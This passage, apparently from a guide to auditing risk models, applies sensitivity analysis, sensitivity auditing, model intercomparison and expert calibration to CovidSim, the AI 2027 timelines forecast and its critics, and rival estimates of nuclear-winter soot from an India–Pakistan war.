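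The indices also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If a team is overconfident about the first factor and gives its logarithm a standard deviation of 0.2, that factor's share of the variance falls from 78% to 12%. When a small community shares a wrong number and is sure of it, the analysis will therefore make that number look unimportant. The fuel figure is a mild example, because the newer American estimate of 20.8 tonnes per person is outside the old range of 7 to 15. Extending the range to include it raises fuel's share of the variance from 21% to 35% in the comparison with soot yield. It is best to ask outsiders for the ranges, as with the neutral values in the ledger, and then start with inputs that have both a high index and a low pedigree score.

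### A pandemic model with 940 parameters

CovidSim, a model from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who infect one another at home, school, university and work. The British government relied partly on the model when it changed its COVID-19 policy in March 2020. In 2021, a team of computational scientists published a global sensitivity analysis of CovidSim.

The team counted 940 parameters. Many, such as those for vaccines, played no part in the COVID-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial modellers, the team tested 60 and kept the 19 that mattered in exploratory runs. Trying just two values for each of the 19 would take more than 500,000 runs to cover every combination, so the team used a method that adds runs only where an input is found to have an effect. This method needed 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

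The three most influential parameters were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before people with symptoms isolated themselves, and the extent to which social distancing reduced contacts. By themselves, they explained about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. Interactions among all 19 parameters explained roughly 20% and 10%. The standard deviation averaged about 20% of the mean for the inputs, compared with 61% and 39% for predicted deaths, so the model amplified the uncertainty two to three times.

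Imperial's March 2020 report predicted 8,700 deaths under the stricter scenario. The average in the new analysis was almost twice as high, and the upper tail reached five or six times the report's figure. That figure was near the lower edge of the 68% interval, which suggests that about five sixths of the distribution lay above it. Either the report used input values that tended to give fewer deaths, or the team's ranges extended further towards values that give more. We can't tell which from the sensitivity indices, but they show which three inputs to check first.

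More people died than the stricter scenario implied, and the looser scenario did not match the data well either. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly, probably because the virus had been spreading in Britain for longer than the report assumed. Imperial's modellers had not claimed that their figures would match what happened in the coming months. The new analysis did not undermine their main message that Britain would need several measures at once.

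### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. The group's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the model behind the scenario's dates, predicts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

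The simpler of its two methods, time-horizon extension, starts with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. The model starts with a 15-minute horizon that doubles every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. It extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, set that threshold at 10 years of human work, while the other set it at a month and a half. The model then adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, for which *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives a median of four months. Finally, it brings the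 date forward to allow for AI's help with research.

The forecasters gave a 45% probability to a superexponential curve, meaning one that grows faster than an exponential, and 10% to a slower curve. The rest went to an ordinary exponential. On their superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so

time for n doublings = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

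As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months. In general, the horizon becomes infinite after T₀/α months, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. That time does not depend on the starting horizon. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach each threshold before the model's last two adjustments are applied, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

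| Starting horizon | Threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

In a small global sensitivity analysis of this part of the model, the doubling time follows a lognormal distribution with the published range, and the curve and the threshold each take one of two options with equal probability. The doubling time explains about 69% of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time, the choice of curve 21%, the threshold 9% and interactions 1%. But METR's data constrain the doubling time much more than they constrain the curve, and choosing the superexponential curve halves the waiting time for the 10-year threshold.

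The starting horizon and the 10% reduction per doubling have indices of zero because the original simulation never varied them. But the result depends heavily on the reduction. The superexponential curve reaches the 10-year threshold after 37 months with a 10% reduction, 51 months with 5%, and 22 months with 20%.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected to both the model's form and its presentation. The most striking objection concerned the starting time horizon. When a Reddit user changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The starting value hardly mattered on the superexponential curve but mattered a great deal on the others, so the test is less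 damaging to the model than the most likely date alone suggests.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. The forecasters think the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. Starting at 15 nanoseconds delays the 10-year threshold by eight months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but by about 160 years if it is lengthened as they recommend.

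They are right about this test, because changing one input at a time produced a combination that their theory rules out. Ordinary Sobol indices would have the same problem because they assume independent inputs. But the reply does not show that the curve has the right shape. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for why it might be right, and their forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique.

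The forecasters' main argument for the superexponential curve is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They add that very long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so each further doubling should require less new ability. titotal doubts this because AI systems have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short tasks.

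The argument about infinity is sound if one accepts its premise, but it does not establish when growth speeds up or by how much. Lifland tested the 10% figure by estimating how hard different doublings were without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. By his estimates, the published curve speeds up too much early on and too little later.

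titotal also found that the code and the write-up differed. The second method, which the forecasters preferred, starts with the date when AI will reach the level of the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves. titotal at first wrote that the write-up left these ranges out, then corrected this, because they were in one of its tables. The forecasters replied that they had meant to adjust the fitted curve by judgement, and agreed that they should have said so more clearly. They also apologised for a widely shared graph that did not come from the model and contained a separate coding error.

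The most consequential error was in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied progress had become 66% faster since 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI made it only 3% to 30% faster. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated between the starting speed of 1.1 times normal and the final speed of 8.5 times. Halfway through, the code used the geometric mean of those figures, 3.06. Lifland had intended to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87 (the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, plus 1). Fixing this error delayed the median date by nine months.

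The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The changes that the two critics prompted, along with a few improvements the forecasters made on their own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters also dropped one argument for the superexponential curve and admitted that their reasoning had been underdeveloped. But they kept the curve, and now think they should have given it more than 45%.

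### Later models and new evidence

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model and put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, the forecasts were moving earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

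In August 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including disagreements about the curve that lead to vastly different dates. It added two methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when coding is fully automated. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With the same doubling time but a present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait falls to 13 months. With a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it rises to 44 months. The result depends heavily on the estimate of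 present uplift, which better measurements can improve.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be, because the same people chose the parameters and the methods share much of the same model. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledged they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

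In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

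All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would rather rely entirely on such AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the team kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median fell to February 2027. That result needs particular caution because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

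In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should have become shorter, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also points out that small differences in how quickly an exponential accelerates can dramatically change the date. The new evidence therefore doesn't remove the sensitivity that titotal found.

titotal showed that much of the early date came from the curve the forecasters had chosen, but this did not show that the date was wrong. If a model would give an early date whether or not advanced AI was close, its output is not evidence either way. A reader who had relied on it should go back to what the other evidence supports, and should not conclude that advanced AI is far away. The forecasters corrected a real error that made AI speed up research too much in their model, yet their later model turned out to predict too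 little speed-up. Nor does the November evidence show that the original curve was right. METR measured how fast one company's progress had become, which is a better reason to expect an early date than the assumption that every doubling takes 10% less time.

### Auditing the whole exercise

The AI 2027 dispute was partly about how sensitive a date was to its inputs, but also about what the forecast left out, whether readers could follow the method, and how much certainty the graphs conveyed. Sensitivity auditing extends sensitivity analysis to such questions. Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz, a co-creator of the NUSAP scheme, set out seven rules for it in 2014.

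| Rule | What the assessor asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use models to clarify, not to obscure | Does the complexity improve the answer? | titotal's objection to fitting many parameters to eleven data points |
| Hunt for assumptions | Which choices appear only in the code? | The way the AI 2027 code interpolated research speed |
| Detect pseudoscience | Has anyone understated or exaggerated the uncertainty to get a usable answer? | A starting horizon and a 10% reduction with no ranges |
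| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the team test the model before others relied on it? | The CovidSim analysis, published almost a year after the government used the model |
| Aim for transparency | Can an outsider run the model and follow it? | The public AI 2027 code, which let critics find errors |
| Do the right sums | Does the model answer the question that matters to the decision? | Soot from a hundred bombs on city centres, quoted as the effect of a likely war |
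| Focus the analysis | Did the team vary the important inputs together? | The reduction from 940 CovidSim parameters to 19 |

The examples show where each question applies, and don't imply that anyone acted in bad faith. A modeller may leave an input unvaried to hide uncertainty, but may also do so because of a deadline. Several rules require judgement, and a determined critic could find fault with any model under all seven, so the assessor should put the same questions to the critics. titotal declined to offer a competing forecast and endorsed none of the six curves, which was a reasonable way to show that the data allow many dates. But it leaves someone who has to plan for AI without a probability to use.

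An assessor can also ask whether a decision would change anywhere within the range of plausible results. If it would not, the dispute over the curve matters less than it appears to. The AI Futures Project argued that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. titotal advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agreed, but said that such plans must also work if advanced AI arrives soon.

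### Processes missing from the model

A sensitivity analysis cannot vary a process that the model leaves out. Varying Fouchier's eight reductions, for example, would never have revealed the risk of staff sending out a live virus by mistake. The analysis of CovidSim varied 19 inputs and still failed to match the deaths that occurred, because it held the structure of the model and the rest of each scenario fixed. The AI Futures Project's model has no separate term for the supply of training data, and Lifland thinks adding one would probably delay his dates a little.

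An assessor can ask outsiders what is missing, add a rough term with a wide range for each answer, and run the analysis again. If a new term has a high sensitivity index, the original range was too narrow. This works only for omissions someone has thought of.

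## Rebuilding the estimate with rival models

Adding a rough term for a missing process leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If the model has the wrong form or its code contains mistakes, someone has to produce the estimate again.

### Rerunning, rewriting or replacing a model

The easiest way to rebuild an estimate is to rerun the original code with the original inputs. This shows whether the published figures came from the model described in the paper, and it exposes settings the paper left out. A rerun would have failed to reproduce one widely shared AI 2027 graph, which did not come from the forecasters' model. But if the code has a bug, a rerun will produce the same wrong number.

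In a rewrite, someone programs the same equations from the written description without looking at the original code. If the two programs disagree, either one of them contains a mistake or the description is incomplete. A rewrite could have caught the AI 2027 interpolation error, because a programmer who knew only the starting and final research speeds would have had to ask how the speed changes between them. The programmer should record the first result before comparing it with the published one. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep correcting the new program until it matches, which can copy the bug.

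The third option is to build a new model for the same question, using different equations and data. Only a new model can expose a wrong structural assumption, but its results are the hardest to interpret. When two models differ in dozens of ways, any of those differences could explain the gap between their results.

| Method | What stays the same | Errors it can expose | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
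| Rerun | Code and inputs | Misreported results, hidden settings | Bugs, bad inputs, wrong structure |
| Rewrite | Equations and inputs | Bugs, gaps in the description | Bad inputs, wrong structure |
| New model | The question | Wrong structure, missing processes | Assumptions that both models share |

### One war, two estimates of the smoke

Several groups have simulated the same nuclear war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons over the other's cities. Their results range from no effect on the global climate to the coldest surface temperatures in a thousand years.

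The coldest result comes from *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, by Mills and colleagues. They took a soot injection of 5 Tg from the formula in Toon's 2007 paper rather than simulating any fires. The formula assumes that rain removes 20% of the soot early on, so the fires would have emitted about 6 Tg. Hess, a retired atmospheric scientist who worked on neither study, compares this one with its main rival in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020).

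Hess reports that Mills and colleagues spread the soot evenly between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres above the two countries. They chose that height to match simulations of smoke from the 1943 Hamburg fire and a Canadian forest fire. The stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg but at 16 to 19 kilometres over South Asia, so the soot still had to rise to reach it. In the simulation, sunlight heated the soot, and 60% to 70% of it reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The soot there took 8.7 years to fall to 37% of its initial amount (its e-folding time), compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier studies. The surface stayed cooler for more than 25 years because the ocean had lost heat and the sea ice had grown.

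In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires as well as the climate. They modelled the fireball, the ignition and spread of the fire, and the rise of the smoke, then put the resulting soot into CESM, the climate model that Mills had used. The fires emitted about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority never rose above 12 kilometres. Most of it was below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months, according to Hess. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

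The Los Alamos team also ran CESM with 5 Tg of soot placed high in the atmosphere, as Mills had done, and found climate effects similar to those in earlier studies. The soot's e-folding time was 8.4 years, close to Mills's 8.7. With the soot from the team's own fire simulation, it was 4.2 years. If the decay stayed exponential, 30% of the soot would remain after ten years in the first case and 9% in the second. Both runs used the same climate model, so the difference came from the amount and height of the soot.

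Toon's emitted total of about 6 Tg and the Los Alamos total of 3.7 Tg are close only because two large differences almost cancel out, so comparing the totals alone would miss both. In Toon's formula, all the fuel burns and about 2% of it becomes soot. In the Los Alamos model, only a small part of the fuel burns, but the team assumed that all the carbon in that part became soot. The team later said that this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. With that correction, the fires would emit between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg, roughly 17 to 170 times less than Toon's figure.

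### Robock's objections and the Los Alamos reply

In 2019 Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study. According to Hess, their main objection was that the team had not simulated a firestorm. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single rising column that sucks in air from all sides and can carry smoke very high. A firestorm needs at least about 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and wind below 3.6 metres per second.

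The Los Alamos team based the fuel in its simulation on a suburb of Atlanta because they had data for it and, as employees of a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to choose a foreign city as a target. Robock's group calculated that the suburb had only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the area the bomb would burn, and 0.91 across the whole simulated area. Each of the hundred Indian and Pakistani targets in the earlier studies had more than ten times as much.

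Reisner, Koo and colleagues answered with new simulations in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). Hess reports that raising the fuel from 1 to 4 grams per square centimetre doubled the soot, while raising it from 1 to 72 grams, near the top of Toon's range for the largest targets, increased the soot only about sixfold. Toon's formula makes soot proportional to fuel, so it would have predicted a 72-fold increase. The team attributes the difference to intense fires running short of oxygen. This is a serious challenge to the formula, but a hotter fire also sends its smoke higher, so the amount of soot alone does not determine how much would reach the stratosphere.

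Robock's group also objected that the simulated wind was too strong. The reply gives a surface wind of 2.4 metres per second, below the firestorm limit. But *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) gives the Los Alamos surface wind as 6 metres per second, which is above the limit. Rerunning the simulation would show which figure applied near the fire.

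The objection about moisture was more successful. When damp air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the smoke higher. The Los Alamos team had assumed dry air and so left out this effect. In its reply, the team agreed that the question needed more research, but argued that the same clouds produce rain, which might remove more of the smoke than the 20% that Mills had assumed.

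Redfern and colleagues used a weather model with a fire component to test how moisture and wind affect smoke height, for fires with a radius of two or four kilometres. Moisture had the largest effect and raised the smoke, while faster winds kept it lower. The moisture result supports Robock's objection about dry air. However, rain could not remove smoke in these simulations, so they don't test the Los Alamos argument about rain. Toon was a co-author, so the study is not an outside check. It lists its simplifications and which way each one pushes the result, which saves a reviewer much of the work of building a ledger. For example, ignoring the shortage of oxygen produces too much smoke, and using forest fuel, which is sparser than a city's, produces too little.

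The last dispute was about the length of the Los Alamos fire simulation, which covered 40 minutes, while Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. The reply argues that paper and other light materials burn first and produce most of the soot that can rise high, while heavier items such as furniture smoulder later. This is plausible, but a 40-minute simulation cannot test it.

Reisner's team accepted that their simulation produced no firestorm, and argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most of the buildings are concrete. They also defended their result as an upper bound because they had turned all the burned carbon into soot. That assumption sets an upper limit on how much soot a given fire makes, but not on how high the soot rises. The National Academies committee reports that heat from condensation can raise a plume by several kilometres. If the dry air in the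 simulation kept the smoke too low, most of the extra soot would have rained out with the rest.

### Livermore's two answers

The third estimate comes from the Livermore weapons laboratory. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated the smoke plumes in a weather model, then put the soot into the atmosphere component of E3SM, a climate model that grew out of CESM. It repeated the simulation with different amounts of fuel for the fires.

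When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the average global climate. When a hundred fires resembling historical urban firestorms each burned 16 grams per square centimetre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in previous simulations. Livermore's results therefore support those of Los Alamos for sparse fuel and those of Mills for dense fuel, except on how long the effect lasts.

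*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, *Physics Today*, 2026) cites Livermore among the groups that found similar results for similar amounts of smoke. This is a fair description of the dense case, but the sentence omits that the sparse case had no effect.

Livermore's 16 grams is the fuel that burns, whereas the 72 grams in the Los Alamos reply is all the fuel present, which can be much more. The original Los Alamos total of 3.7 Tg is 37,000 tonnes per bomb, or about 0.28 grams of soot per square centimetre if it all came from 13 square kilometres. The run with the most fuel would have produced about 1.7 grams. If carbon makes up half the mass of the fuel, that fire burned about 3.4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, far below Livermore's dense case. The two laboratories could therefore agree completely on how smoke rises and still disagree about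 this war, because they disagree about how much of a city would burn.

### Where the three estimates part

| Step | Mills and colleagues | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 of 15 kilotons (assumed) | Same | Same |
| Fuel | Estimated from population, in Toon's 2007 paper | About 1 g/cm², from a suburb of Atlanta; later 4 and 72 | 1 to 16 g/cm² burned (assumed) |
| Share of fuel that burns | All (assumed) | Computed over 40 minutes | Not computed, since the fuel burned is an input |
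| Soot | 5 Tg after early rain (assumed) | 3.7 Tg emitted, with all burned carbon becoming soot (assumed) | Varies with the fuel burned |
| Height of the smoke | 9 to 13.5 km (assumed) | Computed in dry air, mostly below 9 km | Computed, and reaches the stratosphere only with dense fuel |
| Climate response | Computed with CESM | Computed with CESM | Computed with E3SM |
| How long it lasts | Soot e-folding time of 8.7 years | Soot e-folding time of 4.2 years | Effect on sunlight for about 4 years with dense fuel, none with sparse |

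In the last row, the 4.2 years for Los Alamos measures how fast the soot disappears, while the 4 years for Livermore measures how long it dims the sun. The two figures are close but not directly comparable.

The three groups disagree mostly about how much burns and how high the smoke rises, which are in the middle of the table. All three find cooling when a lot of soot starts high enough, and they then differ mostly on how long the cooling lasts. The National Academies committee came to a similar view, calling the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" and the understanding of fire substantially weaker. Comparing climate models would therefore not settle the main dispute.

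The fire models need tests against real fires. Robock's group found the Los Alamos team's results hard to interpret because the team had not shown that its model could produce a firestorm. In a 2019 talk, Reisner said that recent simulations of 100-kiloton explosions over Los Angeles and Chicago had not produced a firestorm either. The reason could be the characteristics of American cities or a fault in the model, and simulating a city that did have a firestorm would help to tell which.

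Hamburg is the obvious test case, with an estimated plume height of 9 to 12 kilometres. But researchers would first have to agree on how much fuel was there. A 1986 simulation used about 2.6 grams per square centimetre, according to Redfern and colleagues, while Hess cites estimates of 12 to 47 from Toon's 2007 paper, depending on how densely each block was built. If a model produced a firestorm at 47 grams but not at 2.6, both sides could claim that the test supported them.

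Satellites provide better data on the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020. The National Academies committee combined several studies and estimated that the fires produced 7.5 ± 5.0 Tg of smoke particles, of which 1.1 ± 0.9 Tg reached the stratosphere. It put the average share at 28%, give or take 27 percentage points. This is higher than the 15% obtained by dividing 1.1 by 7.5 because the total is uncertain, and its lower possible values produce some very large shares. In Toon's formula, 80% of the soot escapes the rain, but the comparison is loose because many of the Australian fires never formed the storm clouds that carry smoke upwards. Researchers could still test every fire model against these fires before relying on it for a city.

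### Running every source through every climate model

When finished studies differ in two ways at once, comparing their results can't show how much each difference contributes. In an invented example, one team puts its own soot estimate, A, into climate model 1 and gets 1.6°C of cooling, while another team puts estimate B into model 2 and gets 0.2°C. The results differ by a factor of eight, but nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the soot estimates and how much from the climate models. In a crossed design, the teams also run A in model 2 and B in model 1 to separate the two effects.

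| Soot estimate | Climate model 1 | Climate model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6°C | 0.8°C |
| B | 0.4°C | 0.2°C |

Changing the soot estimate changes the cooling by a factor of four in either model, and changing the model changes it by a factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, the soot accounts for two thirds of the gap. With more estimates and models, the analyst fits

log(cooling) = average + effect of the soot estimate + effect of the climate model + interaction

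The interaction is whatever the first three terms don't explain. If the bottom right cell were 0.1°C, changing the soot estimate would change the result by a factor of four in one model and eight in the other, so no single figure would describe its effect.

In nuclear winter assessments, the choice of climate model and the soot estimate are likely to interact, because the climate model determines part of the smoke's rise. When Cheung and colleagues doubled the soot from 12 to 24 Tg in the Canadian simulations, the peak amount above about 15 kilometres rose 2.6-fold, from 2.0 to 5.2 Tg. More soot absorbs more sunlight and so rises higher. A model that represents this heating differently would change the effect of every soot estimate.

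The entries in the grid should give the height and timing of the soot as well as its mass. If an entry said only "3.7 Tg", each climate team would have to choose the height, which is the main point in dispute. Each combination also needs several runs with slightly different starting weather. One referee doubted some of the Cheung results because three of the four amounts of soot had only three runs each, too few to separate a real effect from normal variation. Four soot estimates, five climate models and five runs of each combination would take 100 simulations, plus runs without soot for comparison.

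Published studies fill only part of such a grid. The Los Alamos team put two soot estimates through one climate model. For a larger war, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, put 150 Tg of soot through two climate models, and temperatures fell by more than 8°C in both. Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists seven simulations of 5 Tg over India and Pakistan. These fill a single row of the grid because they all start with the same amount of soot. The two papers cited in the list to justify that amount were both led by Toon, and four of the seven simulations used versions of the same atmospheric model, WACCM.

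The settings are not always clear either. According to the Rutgers list, both Mills and Los Alamos injected their soot on 15 May, but Hess says both started their simulations on 1 January and that Mills repeated the experiment in May. Mills found that the season made little difference, so the discrepancy is probably harmless here, but an agreed protocol would prevent such discrepancies from mattering elsewhere.

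### What the National Academies recommended

In a model intercomparison project, several teams run different models with the same inputs and report the same types of output. Climate scientists have organised more than thirty, on subjects from sea ice to El Niño. In 2025 a National Academies committee found too little modelling and testing of the effects of nuclear war, and recommended that US agencies support a series of such projects.

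The committee's plan follows the chain from weapons and fuel through fire and smoke to climate, crops and food. At each stage, the teams would identify the lowest and highest plausible results and give the next stage a set of fixed inputs covering that range. The climate teams would all receive the same amounts and heights of smoke, so any difference between their results would come from their models.

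This isolates each stage well, but someone still has to combine the stages into a final estimate. If every stage passed on only its highest value, that estimate would have the same problem as a product of five cautious factors. A forecast also needs a probability for each fixed input, and the teams that ran the models may not be the best people to assign those probabilities. A crossed design can use the same simulations, provided that the inputs include the actual estimates from Toon's group, Los Alamos and Livermore as well as the extremes.

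### How an intercomparison can mislead

Models from different institutions can share default settings. Cheung and colleagues used the separately developed Canadian model, but they injected the soot evenly over one week between 300 and 150 hectopascals, the same band Mills had used. They also assumed, like Mills and Los Alamos, that soot particles attract water from the start. If that is wrong, rain removes soot too easily in all three studies. In five of the seven simulations on the Rutgers list, particles could not stick together. If real particles do, soot lasts too long in those simulations.

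Another common default is to model smoke as pure soot. The 2020 Australian smoke behaved in simulations as if it contained about 2.5% black carbon, with the rest organic material that absorbs less sunlight. Pure soot heats up faster, rises higher and stays longer. Smoke from burning cities would probably contain more soot than forest smoke, but the National Academies committee says that nobody has established how much. An intercomparison that gave every team pure soot would hide this uncertainty. Its organisers should therefore vary at least some of the shared settings.

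Teams may also feel pressure to agree. In the Canadian simulations with 12 Tg of soot, the world was 0.36°C warmer than normal in the first summer, before it cooled again. In his review of Cheung and colleagues, Robock called this result strange and asked for charts showing the soot and clouds at each height. The request was sensible, since the model became unstable above about 40 Tg. The second referee also asked for a better explanation. But if referees demand such charts only from teams with unusual results, they will miss mistakes that produce the expected answer. Over time, the models' results will converge without becoming more accurate.

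The small number of specialists makes this harder to avoid. Toon (2013), in *Interactive comment on “Climate and chemistry effects of a regional scale nuclear conflict”*, reviewed the study in which Stenke's team used another climate model with the 5 Tg figure that Toon had helped to produce. He signed the review, so readers could take his involvement into account. In an intercomparison, every team should submit its results before seeing the others' and provide the same charts, whether or not its answer looks odd. The organisers should keep the first submissions so that readers can see which results changed later and why.

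Finally, people tend to treat the spread between models as the whole uncertainty. The e-folding times in Mills and the earlier studies range from 4 to 8.7 years, but all of those simulations started with soot already high in the atmosphere. The range therefore leaves out the possibility that little soot gets there, and adding more climate models to the same row would not reveal it. Someone who took the range as complete would conclude that soot from this war would certainly stay in the stratosphere for years.

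### Progress in 2026

The 2026 Exeter and Montreal studies each added simulations to the grid, but both used existing soot figures. Cheung and colleagues called for systematic intercomparisons. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, supported their work. In August 2026 Robock, Xia and Mian wrote that key US federal agencies offered no funding for research on these questions. They identified how fuel and fire behave after an attack on a city as a key unknown, and called for coordinated studies involving both universities and the weapons laboratories.

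Access to existing results has improved. Harrison (2026), in *Accessible Climate and Impact Model Output*, describes simulation output that other researchers can use to study the human and environmental effects of nuclear conflict. This access makes published results easier to check, but it will probably also lead to more papers based on the same simulations. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* proposes that other teams at least try to reproduce the climate results with different models.

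A smaller project could fill two more cells of the grid without a full programme. Los Alamos could give its smoke profile to the Exeter and Canadian teams, who could run it in their existing climate simulations. The fire models need a separate comparison, in which Los Alamos, Livermore and Redfern's group all simulate Hamburg with the same fuel and weather. Livermore and Redfern's group both used versions of the Weather Research and Forecasting model, so agreement between them would count for less than agreement between either of them and Los Alamos.

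## Testing experts on known outcomes and against outside forecasters

Rival models can all be wrong if the experts who build them share a mistaken belief, so the assessor should also test the experts. The assessor cannot score them on a catastrophe that has not happened, but can score them on related questions with known answers, check their short-term forecasts as results come in, and put the same questions to outsiders.

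### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke developed the best-known test of this kind in the 1980s. The assessor mixes the questions of interest with about a dozen seed questions from the experts' field. The assessor knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the intervals contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

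As Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, the method gives each expert a calibration score and an information score. For the calibration score, the assessor counts how often the truth fell in each interval. If sᵢ is the observed share in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share and N is the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D. *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes it as a p-value, which here is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

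| Expert | Truth below 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above 95th percentile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

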